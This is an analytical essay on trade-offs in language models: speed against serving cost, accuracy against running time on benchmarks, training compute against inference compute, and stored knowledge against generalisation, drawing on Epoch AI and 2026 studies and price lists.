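This calculation also gives the rule that speed falls with the square root of a dense model's size. The rule fits Google's published results for its PaLM models well. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and scaling up from the smallest model by the rule gives about 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule holds only for well-run dense models on similar hardware. Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs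 Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, tested small models on three kinds of processor and found that the choice of processor mattered most and that parameter count alone did not reliably predict speed.

### Two measurements from 2026

Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism*, measured how different ways of splitting a model across chips affect its speed. They ran Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips and compared two methods and two combinations of them. In tensor parallelism, all the chips work on every layer together, as in the example above. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds its own group of layers and passes its results to the next chip.

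They measured two delays separately: the time before the first token appears and the time between later tokens. With 128 requests running at once and 1,200 tokens in each, pure tensor parallelism had the longest wait for the first token and the shortest gaps between later ones. Pure pipelining had the shortest wait and the longest gaps, and mixtures of the two fell in between. Pipelining processes prompts faster because the chips don't have to exchange results for the whole prompt after every multiplication, but it generates later tokens more slowly because each one has to pass through all eight chips in turn.

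The best choice therefore depends on how long a user will wait for an answer to begin. In a second test, with 256 requests at once, Mirzaei and Mitra counted only the requests that started within a time limit. Pure pipelining completed the most requests per second when the limit was 5 or 10 seconds. A mixture of the two methods did best at 20 seconds, and pure tensor parallelism, which has the higher throughput, did best at 25.

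The measurements leave out the obvious alternative of running a complete copy of the model on each chip. At two bytes per parameter the model needs 28 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141, so a copy would fit and the chips would not need to communicate with each other. This may well be cheaper for users who do not need more speed than one chip provides, so the true frontier could lie further out than the measured one.

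The second study, *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), compared methods of making a model cheaper or faster. The researchers took 54 measurements of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three NVIDIA chips: the cheap L4, the A100 and the H100. Each request had a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. They tested accuracy separately on 200 school mathematics problems, then used a simulator fitted to the measurements to compare 36 combinations of chip and method.

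Half of the 36 set-ups were dominated. Among the rest, the best for a strict time limit used an H100 and cost $4.62 per million tokens, while the cheapest acceptable one used an A100 and cost $0.106. This 44-fold range is an estimate because both set-ups skip parts of the attention calculation using a method that Tumkur and colleagues could only simulate. The best choices also depend on rental prices. If the A100 cost 50% more to rent, the much slower L4 would become the cheapest choice.

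### What laboratories charge for speed

Outsiders have to rely on prices to trace speed against cost for the leading models. Several laboratories now sell the same model at more than one speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode that makes Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change in the quality of its answers, for $80 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $40. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol at $40, and its *Flagship models* lists a standard price of $20.

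Later prices in the same OpenAI list cover a wider range of speeds for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Mode | Price per million output tokens | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

At face value, the fast modes are a good bargain because they offer 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. In the eight-chip example, doubling the speed by shrinking the batch cost about five times as much, while going from one chip to four gave 3.6 times the speed for 12% more. The prices would make sense if the standard modes ran on the flat part of the frontier, where extra speed costs little.

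That inference is weak, though, because prices can change when the hardware does not. OpenAI will double the price of Ultrafast on a date it has already announced, and the cost of running the model is unlikely to double overnight. In 2026 Anthropic made fast mode three times cheaper with Claude Opus 4.8 and left the standard price alone, according to a guide to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. This implies that the price of fast mode fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price. Better engineering may explain some of the cut, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The speeds are also maximums ("up to 2.5 times" the standard speed), and the standard speed keeps changing. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the new models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors and cost 20% less.

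Prices also depend on how much buyers value speed. Epoch AI found that it could match 2024 speeds and prices by assuming that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Such a buyer would pay up to 16 times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and so would never choose standard mode when the faster mode costs only twice as much. Many customers evidently care much less about speed. OpenAI sells batch processing at half price to customers who can wait, and Anthropic recommends standard mode for long tasks that run without supervision.

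### Moving the frontier without changing the answers

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a smaller one to draft several tokens at a time, for example five. The large model then calculates the probability of all five in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token because it reads the weights only once. It always keeps a drafted token if it assigns it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to its own estimate divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. The resulting text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token.

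If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes g guesses, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

(1 − aᵍ) / (1 − a)

With five guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, a round yields about 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes 1.5 times as long as writing one token normally, so the text appears about 2.2 times as fast. At a 30% acceptance rate, a round would yield only 1.4 tokens, and the method would slow the model. Epoch AI measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for Llama models.

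In Epoch AI's calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding raises the best-value speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by only 12%. The best batch shrinks from 80 users to 26 because checking guessed tokens uses spare arithmetic capacity that could otherwise serve more users.

Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps, because the chip has less to read. Epoch AI's figures for Llama 3 70B improve on both axes at once:

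| Bits per weight | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

Rounding the weights can change the answers, however, so these gains come without a trade-off only if accuracy holds up. For Tumkur and colleagues' model, 8-bit weights cut the time per token by 35–39% on all three chips, and accuracy was 76.0% instead of 76.5%, a difference well within the sampling error of about three points. Four-bit weights cut the time by 47% on the H100 and by 66% on the L4, but accuracy fell to 72.0%. Most of that loss seems to come from the format of the answers, because under a more lenient rule for finding the final number, the 4-bit version got 81.0% and the original 80.0%. These results cover only one small model and one kind of problem, so they don't show that 8-bit weights are harmless in general.

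Specialised chips move the frontier further. Groq's chips read up to 80 terabytes a second from memory, about 24 times as fast as an H100. In 2024 they generated tokens only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA service. This is about what Epoch AI's simplified formula predicts, since the shortest possible time per token falls only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Groq's chips trade capacity for speed. Each holds about 230 megabytes, so storing the weights of the 70-gigabyte model in the example would take more than 300 of them.

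Cerebras makes each chip out of a whole silicon wafer, so far fewer messages have to travel between chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on this hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* points out that this is an existing model served in a new way. Epoch AI calculates a maximum of 215 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, even with speculative decoding. The maximum speed on one kind of chip is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model can ever run.

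### Mistaking bad tuning for a limit

A failed set-up can look like a trade-off between memory and accuracy. When Tumkur and colleagues stored the model's working memory in 8 bits, it ran at normal speed but got none of the 200 problems right. This doesn't show that saving working memory requires giving up all accuracy, because the test used the simplest method of rounding, without first adjusting the scale of the numbers. Tumkur and colleagues think that a calibrated version may avoid the collapse. The broken set-ups stayed on the formal frontier because nothing else was as fast.

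The same study found no gain from speculative decoding. The serving software did not support a separate small model to guess upcoming tokens, so the study used a method that guesses them from repeated phrases in the text. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's large gains, because those depend on good guesses.

Conversely, a slow or apparently wasteful system can be close to the best available rather than badly tuned. Epoch AI asks whether an eight-chip server that runs Llama 3 70B at 70 tokens a second and uses only 15% of its arithmetic capacity could do better. In its calculation, the best-value set-up without speculative decoding runs at 69 tokens a second for $0.52 per million tokens, and it also uses about 15% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed. The server is therefore already about as good as it can be without speculative decoding.

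A calculated frontier can also be too pessimistic. Even with 8-bit weights, Epoch AI's frontier for Llama 3 70B fell short of what the leading provider was selling in 2024. The calculation assumed one pass of the model per token, but the provider was probably using speculative decoding or something like it.

Other assumptions in the calculation could fail in the same way. Epoch AI allows 6.8 microseconds for NVIDIA's communication software to start each exchange, and another 4 to launch each calculation. Over 320 exchanges, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the 70-gigabyte model to under 290 tokens a second even if reading the weights took no time. Light travels about two kilometres in 6.8 microseconds, so the speed of light accounts for almost none of that delay, and better software or a different chip could remove much of it.

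## Measuring what accuracy costs in running time and training

The batch size and the number of chips affect a model's speed and cost but not its answers. To get better answers, a customer usually has to choose a different model or let the same one reason for longer, and both tend to take more time. Researchers can estimate how much more time by running many models on the same questions and fitting a curve to the best ones. Developers face a related choice earlier, between using compute to train a better model and using it to run a weaker one for longer.

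### Estimating the frontier from test results

Epoch AI compared accuracy with running time on three sets of questions. GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, MATH Level 5 contains hard competition mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains practice questions for an American mathematics contest. Epoch AI recorded each model's share of correct answers and average time per question, counting each effort setting as a separate model. The times must be in seconds, because the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 1.14, and it would not have taken over a minute to answer a multiple-choice question.

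To find the frontier, an assessor sorts the models from fastest to slowest and keeps each one that is more accurate than every faster model. On GPQA Diamond, this leaves 12 of 104 models. DeepSeek-R1 is excluded, for example, because it got 72% right at 279 seconds per question, while OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort got 74% right at 18.5 seconds.

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of the time. A straight line on these scales means that

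error rate = c × time^(−b)

where c and b are constants, so halving the error multiplies the time by 2^(1/b), whatever the starting point. For GPQA Diamond, b is about 0.387, which gives a factor of 6.0. To see how much this depends on the particular models, Epoch AI drew 500 random samples from its data and repeated the whole procedure on each.

| Test | Models on the frontier | Time multiplier per halving of error | 90% range | Multiplier without OpenAI and Google |
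|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6.0 | 5.3–11.3 | 8.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 8 | 1.7 | 1.5–2.4 | 2.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11 | 2.8 | 2.4–3.3 | 3.0 |

OpenAI and Google made 15 of the 19 models that appear on at least one frontier. Without them, the frontier still slopes upwards, but that is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the sorting rule makes every frontier with more than one point slope upwards. The number of models on the frontier is better evidence. If speed and accuracy were unrelated, about five of 104 models would land there by chance, and Epoch AI found 12. On MATH Level 5, it found eight, against an expected five.

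### Working through two points

On GPQA Diamond, o3-mini at medium effort got 74% right at 18.5 seconds per question, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84% right at 61.2 seconds. The error rate fell from 26% to 16%, which is log₂(26/16), or 0.70 halvings. The time rose by a factor of 3.31. The multiplier for a full halving is therefore 3.31^(1/0.70), or about 5.5, close to the 6.0 from the fitted line. (The unit of time cancels out of this calculation.)

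Two points give only a rough estimate. Rounding the accuracies to whole percentages can alone move the multiplier anywhere between 4.7 and 6.7. A third frontier model, Grok-3 mini at low effort, lies between the two, with 76% accuracy at 23.6 seconds. The multiplier is 8.3 from o3-mini to Grok-3 mini and 5.1 from Grok-3 mini to Gemini. A line fitted to all 12 points is less sensitive to any one of them.

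The absolute times are out of date. The newest models in the GPQA data came out in May 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because leading models had saturated it.

Epoch AI's data also contain some evidence on why the multiplier differs so much between tests. Going from medium to high reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score on OTIS Mock AIME, a contest mathematics test, from 64% to 77% and multiplied its time by 1.6, which is about twice the time per halving of error. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same change multiplied the time by 3.5 but raised the score only from 74% to 77%. At that rate, halving the error would take at least 200 times as long. Longer reasoning probably helped so little there because some of the questions require facts that the model never learned. A better score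 on GPQA Diamond therefore mostly required a different model.

### What a higher score costs in November 2026

More recent figures compare ability with cost. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The cost per task covers everything the model reads and writes, including its hidden reasoning. These are figures from November 2026 for models at maximum effort:

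| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember scores 8 points below Muse Wonder, also from Meta, at about a fiftieth of the cost. This comparison overstates how much 8 more points must cost, because Muse Wonder is not on the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol therefore scores 13 points higher than Muse Wonder at about a seventh of the price.

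The undominated models in the table are Muse Ember, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. Going from Muse Ember to GPT-6.2 Sol adds 21 points at about 4 cents per point, and going from there to Claude Fable 5.2 adds 8 points at about $3.20 per point. Returns to spending diminish steeply here. Only an odd choice of scale would remove the effect, because each of the last 8 points would have to count for about 80 times as much as each of the earlier ones. The index can't be used to calculate the time or cost per halving of error, because it isn't a percentage of correct answers. One of its largest components is an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons.

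The most expensive model is also slow. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model's average time per task as 44.1 minutes, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models.

Some of the running time and cost depends on the effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes 22.2 minutes and costs $6.24 per task at maximum effort, compared with 3.6 minutes and $1.42 at low effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, at all five settings on an older version of the index. From the lowest setting to the highest, output tokens rose 11-fold and the score rose from 58 to 66. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score by one point and the cost by 38%.

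These costs are in dollars, and ranking by tokens used can give a different order. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the version of the index used at the time, with fewer tokens. It still cost more per task because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token.

### Compute-optimal training

None of these comparisons includes the compute that went into training. A developer first has to decide how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the standard answer in 2022, with a formula for the loss of a model that has N parameters and trains on D tokens:

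L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so under a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where a small shift in either direction would raise one term as much as it lowered the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found this point at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They trained a model called Chinchilla in this proportion, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

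With 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. A hundred times the training compute therefore gives a model that is ten times as large and takes ten times as many operations per token to run. Epoch AI reported a similar rule of thumb when GPT-4 was new. Across many language models, the compute for a single inference was roughly the square root of the compute for training.

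A compute-optimal model gives the lowest loss for its training budget, but the calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Epoch AI calculated that developers can cut the compute per token to about a fifth by using about 16 times as much compute for training. Epoch AI stops there because it counts only trades at a rate better than 6 to 1, and further savings would be at a worse rate.

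This frontier fits premise 3 of the argument for diminishing returns. The compute-optimal model size minimises training compute, and the curve is flat at that minimum, so the first small reduction in size requires almost no extra training compute. Each further reduction requires more extra compute than the last.

Shrinking a model to a fifth of its compute-optimal size makes sense only if people will use it a great deal. Suppose the compute-optimal model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The version with 20 billion parameters needs about 16 times as much compute to train. It uses less compute per token, but the savings offset the extra training only after it has generated about 110 trillion tokens.

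### Other ways to exchange training for inference

Epoch AI estimated how far several techniques let developers trade between training compute and inference compute. In the table, a range of ten for one kind of compute means that developers can vary it by a factor of ten and keep performance the same by adjusting the other.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
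| Smaller model with more training text | 16 | 5 |
| Tree search in a board game | 40 | 40 |
| Pruning | about 10 | about 10 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks | 10 | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Tree search lets a game program examine many possible continuations before it moves. Each position it examines takes another pass through its neural network, so a deeper search uses more inference compute but no more training. Andy Jones studied this in 2021 with programs that play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Epoch AI repeated and extended the experiments, and found that a program's Elo rating was well described by the sum of two S-shaped functions, one of training compute and one of the number of positions searched, so more search could make up for less training.

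The amount of search needed to replace training depended on how well the programs played. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training, while strong programs needed about 13 times as much to replace a fortyfold increase. Close to perfect play, the trade-off disappeared, and a single combination of search and training used the least of both. The programs could get that close only by searching, because larger networks alone stopped improving at about 500 Elo points below perfect play.

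**Pruning** goes the other way and uses extra training to make a model cheaper to run. After training, the developer removes the parameters closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. If each round removes a fraction x of the remaining parameters, n rounds multiply the training compute by

(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ) / x

Removing 20% of the remaining parameters at a time until a tenth are left takes about ten rounds and 4.5 times the training compute. The extra training is worthwhile because every later use then takes a tenth of the compute. The largest models in the data could lose the most parameters, though Epoch AI suspects this was partly because they were too large for their training data. The evidence comes from image recognition, and a reduced model may not run ten times as fast on ordinary chips when the missing parameters are scattered through it.

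**Repeated sampling** has the widest range when a computer can easily check the answers, as it can with program tests and formal proofs. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of solving it within about 23,000 independent attempts. If answers are hard to check, the model has to choose a few candidates to submit, and the range shrinks to a factor of 10 in training compute and 28 in inference compute.

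**Longer reasoning** also uses more inference compute to get better answers from the same model. Epoch AI gave no range for it. Current models' scores at different effort settings show how performance rises with reasoning, but estimating how much training this replaces also requires each model's training compute, which the leading companies rarely publish.

Combining techniques usually helps less than the separate figures suggest, because two techniques often fix the same errors. Epoch AI expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. Its overall estimates depend on the kind of task:

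| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

For the first row, Epoch AI excluded tasks that need specific factual knowledge. All these figures are several years old and come from a few experiments with much weaker models. The order of the three rows is probably still right, but I would not be surprised if the numbers changed a lot.

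### Choosing training and inference together

A developer who wants to minimise total compute has to add the two parts:

total operations = 6ND + 2N × answers × attempts per answer × tokens per attempt

Suppose a computer can check the answers with negligible computation. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example solves half of the questions per attempt, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It needs two attempts per solution on average, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A compute-optimal model with a tenth of the training compute has about 32 billion parameters. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, it needs 20 attempts per solution on average, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The smaller model saves about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in training but uses about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ more for each solution. It therefore uses less computation in total only if fewer than about 125 million solutions are needed.

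So the best design depends on how many people will use it. Epoch AI concluded that companies would keep inference cheap in mass-market models, but that they or a few customers could get much better results by spending more on each answer. It estimated that on some tasks this could improve results as much as using 100 times the training compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Companies now sell part of that improvement openly through effort settings.

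Reasoning models complicate this calculation. If every model wrote the same number of tokens, longer answers would favour smaller models with more training, just as a larger number of answers would. But a smaller model may need more tokens to reach the same accuracy, or may never reach it, as Qwen3.5-9B's results on OckBench suggest. *Kinetics* measured this relationship between size, tokens and accuracy for models that were already trained. To optimise training as well, a developer has to know how the number of tokens needed changes with the amount of training text.

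### How a measured frontier goes wrong

A model can look both fast and accurate if test questions have leaked into its training data, because it can answer them from memory. Memorising a fifth of the questions removes a fifth of the errors on average. On Epoch AI's fitted line for GPQA Diamond, a model that had not seen the questions would need about 1.8 times as long for the same reduction. Private tests reduce this risk. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of its index that uses private questions or answers to 60% in October 2026. The other 40% could still leak, and a company can train its models on similar tasks.

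Running times also depend on the servers. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 405B took 23 seconds per question on MATH Level 5, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B took 195. On GPQA Diamond, the 70B model took 36 seconds and the 405B model took 68. The models themselves are unlikely to explain this reversal, so the cause is probably different hardware or a busy server. An assessor comparing the models themselves should run them on the same chips, or at least measure each on several days.

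Comparing models at unequal reasoning effort can make a good model look slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of the GPQA questions correctly with each of three limits on its reasoning, but took 113 seconds per question with the lowest limit and 164 with the highest. Anyone who tested only the highest limit would have overestimated the time it needed for that accuracy by 45%.

Scores from different versions of a test should not be plotted on the same graph. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's cost at $3.26 per task in September 2026. The figure was $6.24 by November because the October version of the index had replaced several of the tests.

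Luck distorts frontiers more than averages, because a frontier keeps only the best results. Suppose ten equally good models each have a 75% chance of getting any question right, and each answers 200 questions. If their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 80% on average. If it is also fairly fast, it will join the frontier and displace better models. In Epoch AI's GPQA data, GPT-4.1 took 10.1 seconds and Llama 4 Maverick took 11.5, and both scored 67% after rounding. Maverick, though slower, is on the frontier only because it scored less than one percentage point higher.

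A strict threshold causes the same problem. Tumkur and colleagues required each set-up to keep 95% of the original model's accuracy, which meant a score of about 72.6%. The 4-bit version scored 72.0% and failed, although one or two more correct answers out of 200 would have been enough. The simplest remedy is to retest the models near the frontier on new questions, since a model that scored high by chance will probably score lower the second time.

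## Testing whether stored knowledge competes with generalisation

Most of the trade-offs measured so far involve speed. Premise 2 of the argument for diminishing returns also requires a trade-off between capacity and generalisation, the two axes closest to what people usually mean by intelligence. If storing more facts makes a model worse at unfamiliar problems, a designer with a fixed budget has to choose between a knowledgeable model and a flexible one.

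### The no-free-lunch theorems

People often cite the "no free lunch" theorems as proof that generality involves a trade-off. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. Both concern learners, which are methods that use labelled examples to predict the labels of others.

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible labelling of the data is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on examples they have not seen. With two labels, that average is 50%. A later version, in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, drops this assumption and shows that for every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner does perfectly.

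A small case shows why Wolpert's theorem is true. Suppose a lamp has been on every time somebody checked it, and three checks remain. One learner predicts that it will stay on and another predicts that it will be off from now on. There are eight possible sequences:

| Next three checks | Number of sequences | "Always on" gets right | "Always off" gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every time | 1 | 3 | 0 |
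| On twice | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| On once | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Off every time | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over all eight | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other rule also averages 1.5, because the lamp is on in exactly half of the eight sequences at each check. A learner that gains on some problems therefore loses as much on others. But this result depends on weighting the sequences equally. If the lamp stays on throughout with probability 1/2 and the other seven sequences share the rest equally, "always on" averages 2.14 correct predictions and "always off" averages 0.86.

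The textbook version avoids this assumption but proves less. It guarantees that each learner fails on some tasks, which hardly matters if nobody will ever meet those tasks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, dismisses the theorems for this reason, though it is sympathetic to the idea that generality is hard.

### Why one preference can help in many domains

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. Almost all possible labellings have no pattern, so no short program can reproduce them. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. The labels in real datasets, by contrast, compress well. Wolpert's average is therefore mostly over problems that nobody could learn.

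They also tested whether a single preference for simple explanations helps in unrelated domains. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, laid the numbers out as pixels and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted the labels well even though the tables had no spatial structure. A mathematical bound based on how much the network's learned rule could be compressed explained most of this performance. In another test, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them got longer, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple, repetitive sequences. AIXI has a similar preference for short programs.

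This evidence removes the theoretical reason to expect a trade-off between domains, but how much capacity a broad learner needs is still a question for experiments.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, so nothing about one person helped to predict another. Given the number of options for each, these details and a pronoun come to about 48 bits per person. They trained models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated from the accuracy of each model's answers how many bits it must have stored.

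After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across a wide range of depths, widths and kinds of data. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people. After 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With a fixed amount of memory, an 8-bit model therefore holds more facts than a 4-bit model, even though the 4-bit model can have twice as many parameters.

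Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, anyone with the model needs only 100 more bits to write the sequence down, so the model has stored the other 604. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,600 complete sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the memory each parameter took up but raised the number of bits stored by only 9%.

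Other set-ups give different figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got 0.785 bits per parameter for very small transformers that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model, and describes this as a possible underestimate. The number of bits per parameter depends on the material and the training, but within each set-up storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so arbitrary facts do use up capacity.

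How much of their capacity models use is less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections and assume different amounts of training, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave a very wide range of possible answers.

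General learning ability may need much less room. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) hypothesises, without proof, that no efficient learner is universal, because an agent must start with some information about its environment. Agents would need more of this information to learn a wider range of goals. Raj assumes that an agent that learns as well as a person starts with 400 million bits, based on estimates of the useful information in the human genome. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill 200 million parameters, or 0.2% of a model with 100 billion. Bits of a genome and bits of stored facts are not really interchangeable, so this is only a hint that Raj could be right about the principle even if the starting information takes up little of a model's capacity.

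### What happens when storage fills up

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, which has patterns as well as arbitrary details. They compared each model with a larger one trained on much more data, to separate what the smaller model had memorised about particular training passages from what it had learned about text in general. Models memorised datasets that were small enough to fit within their capacity. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, while memorisation of individual passages declined. Models trained on very large datasets completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data.

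One explanation that seems plausible is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common, which would suggest that memory and generalisation compete directly. The experiment does not show that a smaller model would generalise better from the same text, because the model stayed the same size while the dataset grew, and more data would help generalisation anyway.

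Song and Ye varied the size of the model instead. Their models learned to divide numbers modulo a prime, which means that only the remainder after dividing by the prime counts. With the prime 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. Song and Ye trained the models on half of all possible questions and tested them on the other half. Many small models with plenty of spare capacity learned the general rule straight away. If models generalised only when they ran out of capacity, these models should have memorised the answers first.

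The outcome depended on whether memorisation or generalisation was faster. Song and Ye measured memorisation speed separately, using random answers. By their fitted formula, memorising data that filled 40% of a model's capacity took about 1,000 passes, while memorising the same data in a model twice as large, where they filled 20%, took about 110. Larger models therefore memorised the training answers first and found the rule later, a delay that researchers call grokking. The model size at which this delay began closely followed the size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation, although the predicted size was about 48% too high.

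According to another of the fitted formulas, a model ten times as large needs about a thirteenth as many passes to find the rule. Each pass takes roughly ten times as many operations, so the total compute needed hardly changes. On this task, extra capacity made memorisation much faster without increasing the compute needed to generalise. But this is a toy problem with a single exact rule, and the results may differ for natural text.

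### Adding storage without adding operations

Mixture-of-experts models allow a cleaner test because a developer can increase storage by adding experts, without adding operations per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter as a model with 32 experts, although the latter used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared how the extra storage affects memory and reasoning. In one task, models memorised phone books of invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, whether or not it used them all for each token. In the other task, models had to find the shortest path through 50-point networks that were not in the training data. Adding experts barely improved performance on this task, but making the model wider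 did improve it.

They also proved a version of this for single-layer models, using the task of deciding whether a two-step path connects two points in a network. Attention has to gather everything relevant about that network into a list of numbers, whose length depends on the model's width, before an expert processes it. If the list is too short, it leaves out information that no number of experts can recover. A somewhat wider dense model can solve the task.

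Language models trained on about 65 billion tokens gave similar results. Scores on factual questions rose with total parameters, while scores on mathematics and common sense depended more on the parameters active for each token. In these comparisons, reasoning stopped improving much as experts were added, but it did not get worse. The results therefore show that storage helps factual recall more than reasoning, but they do not yet show a trade-off between the two.

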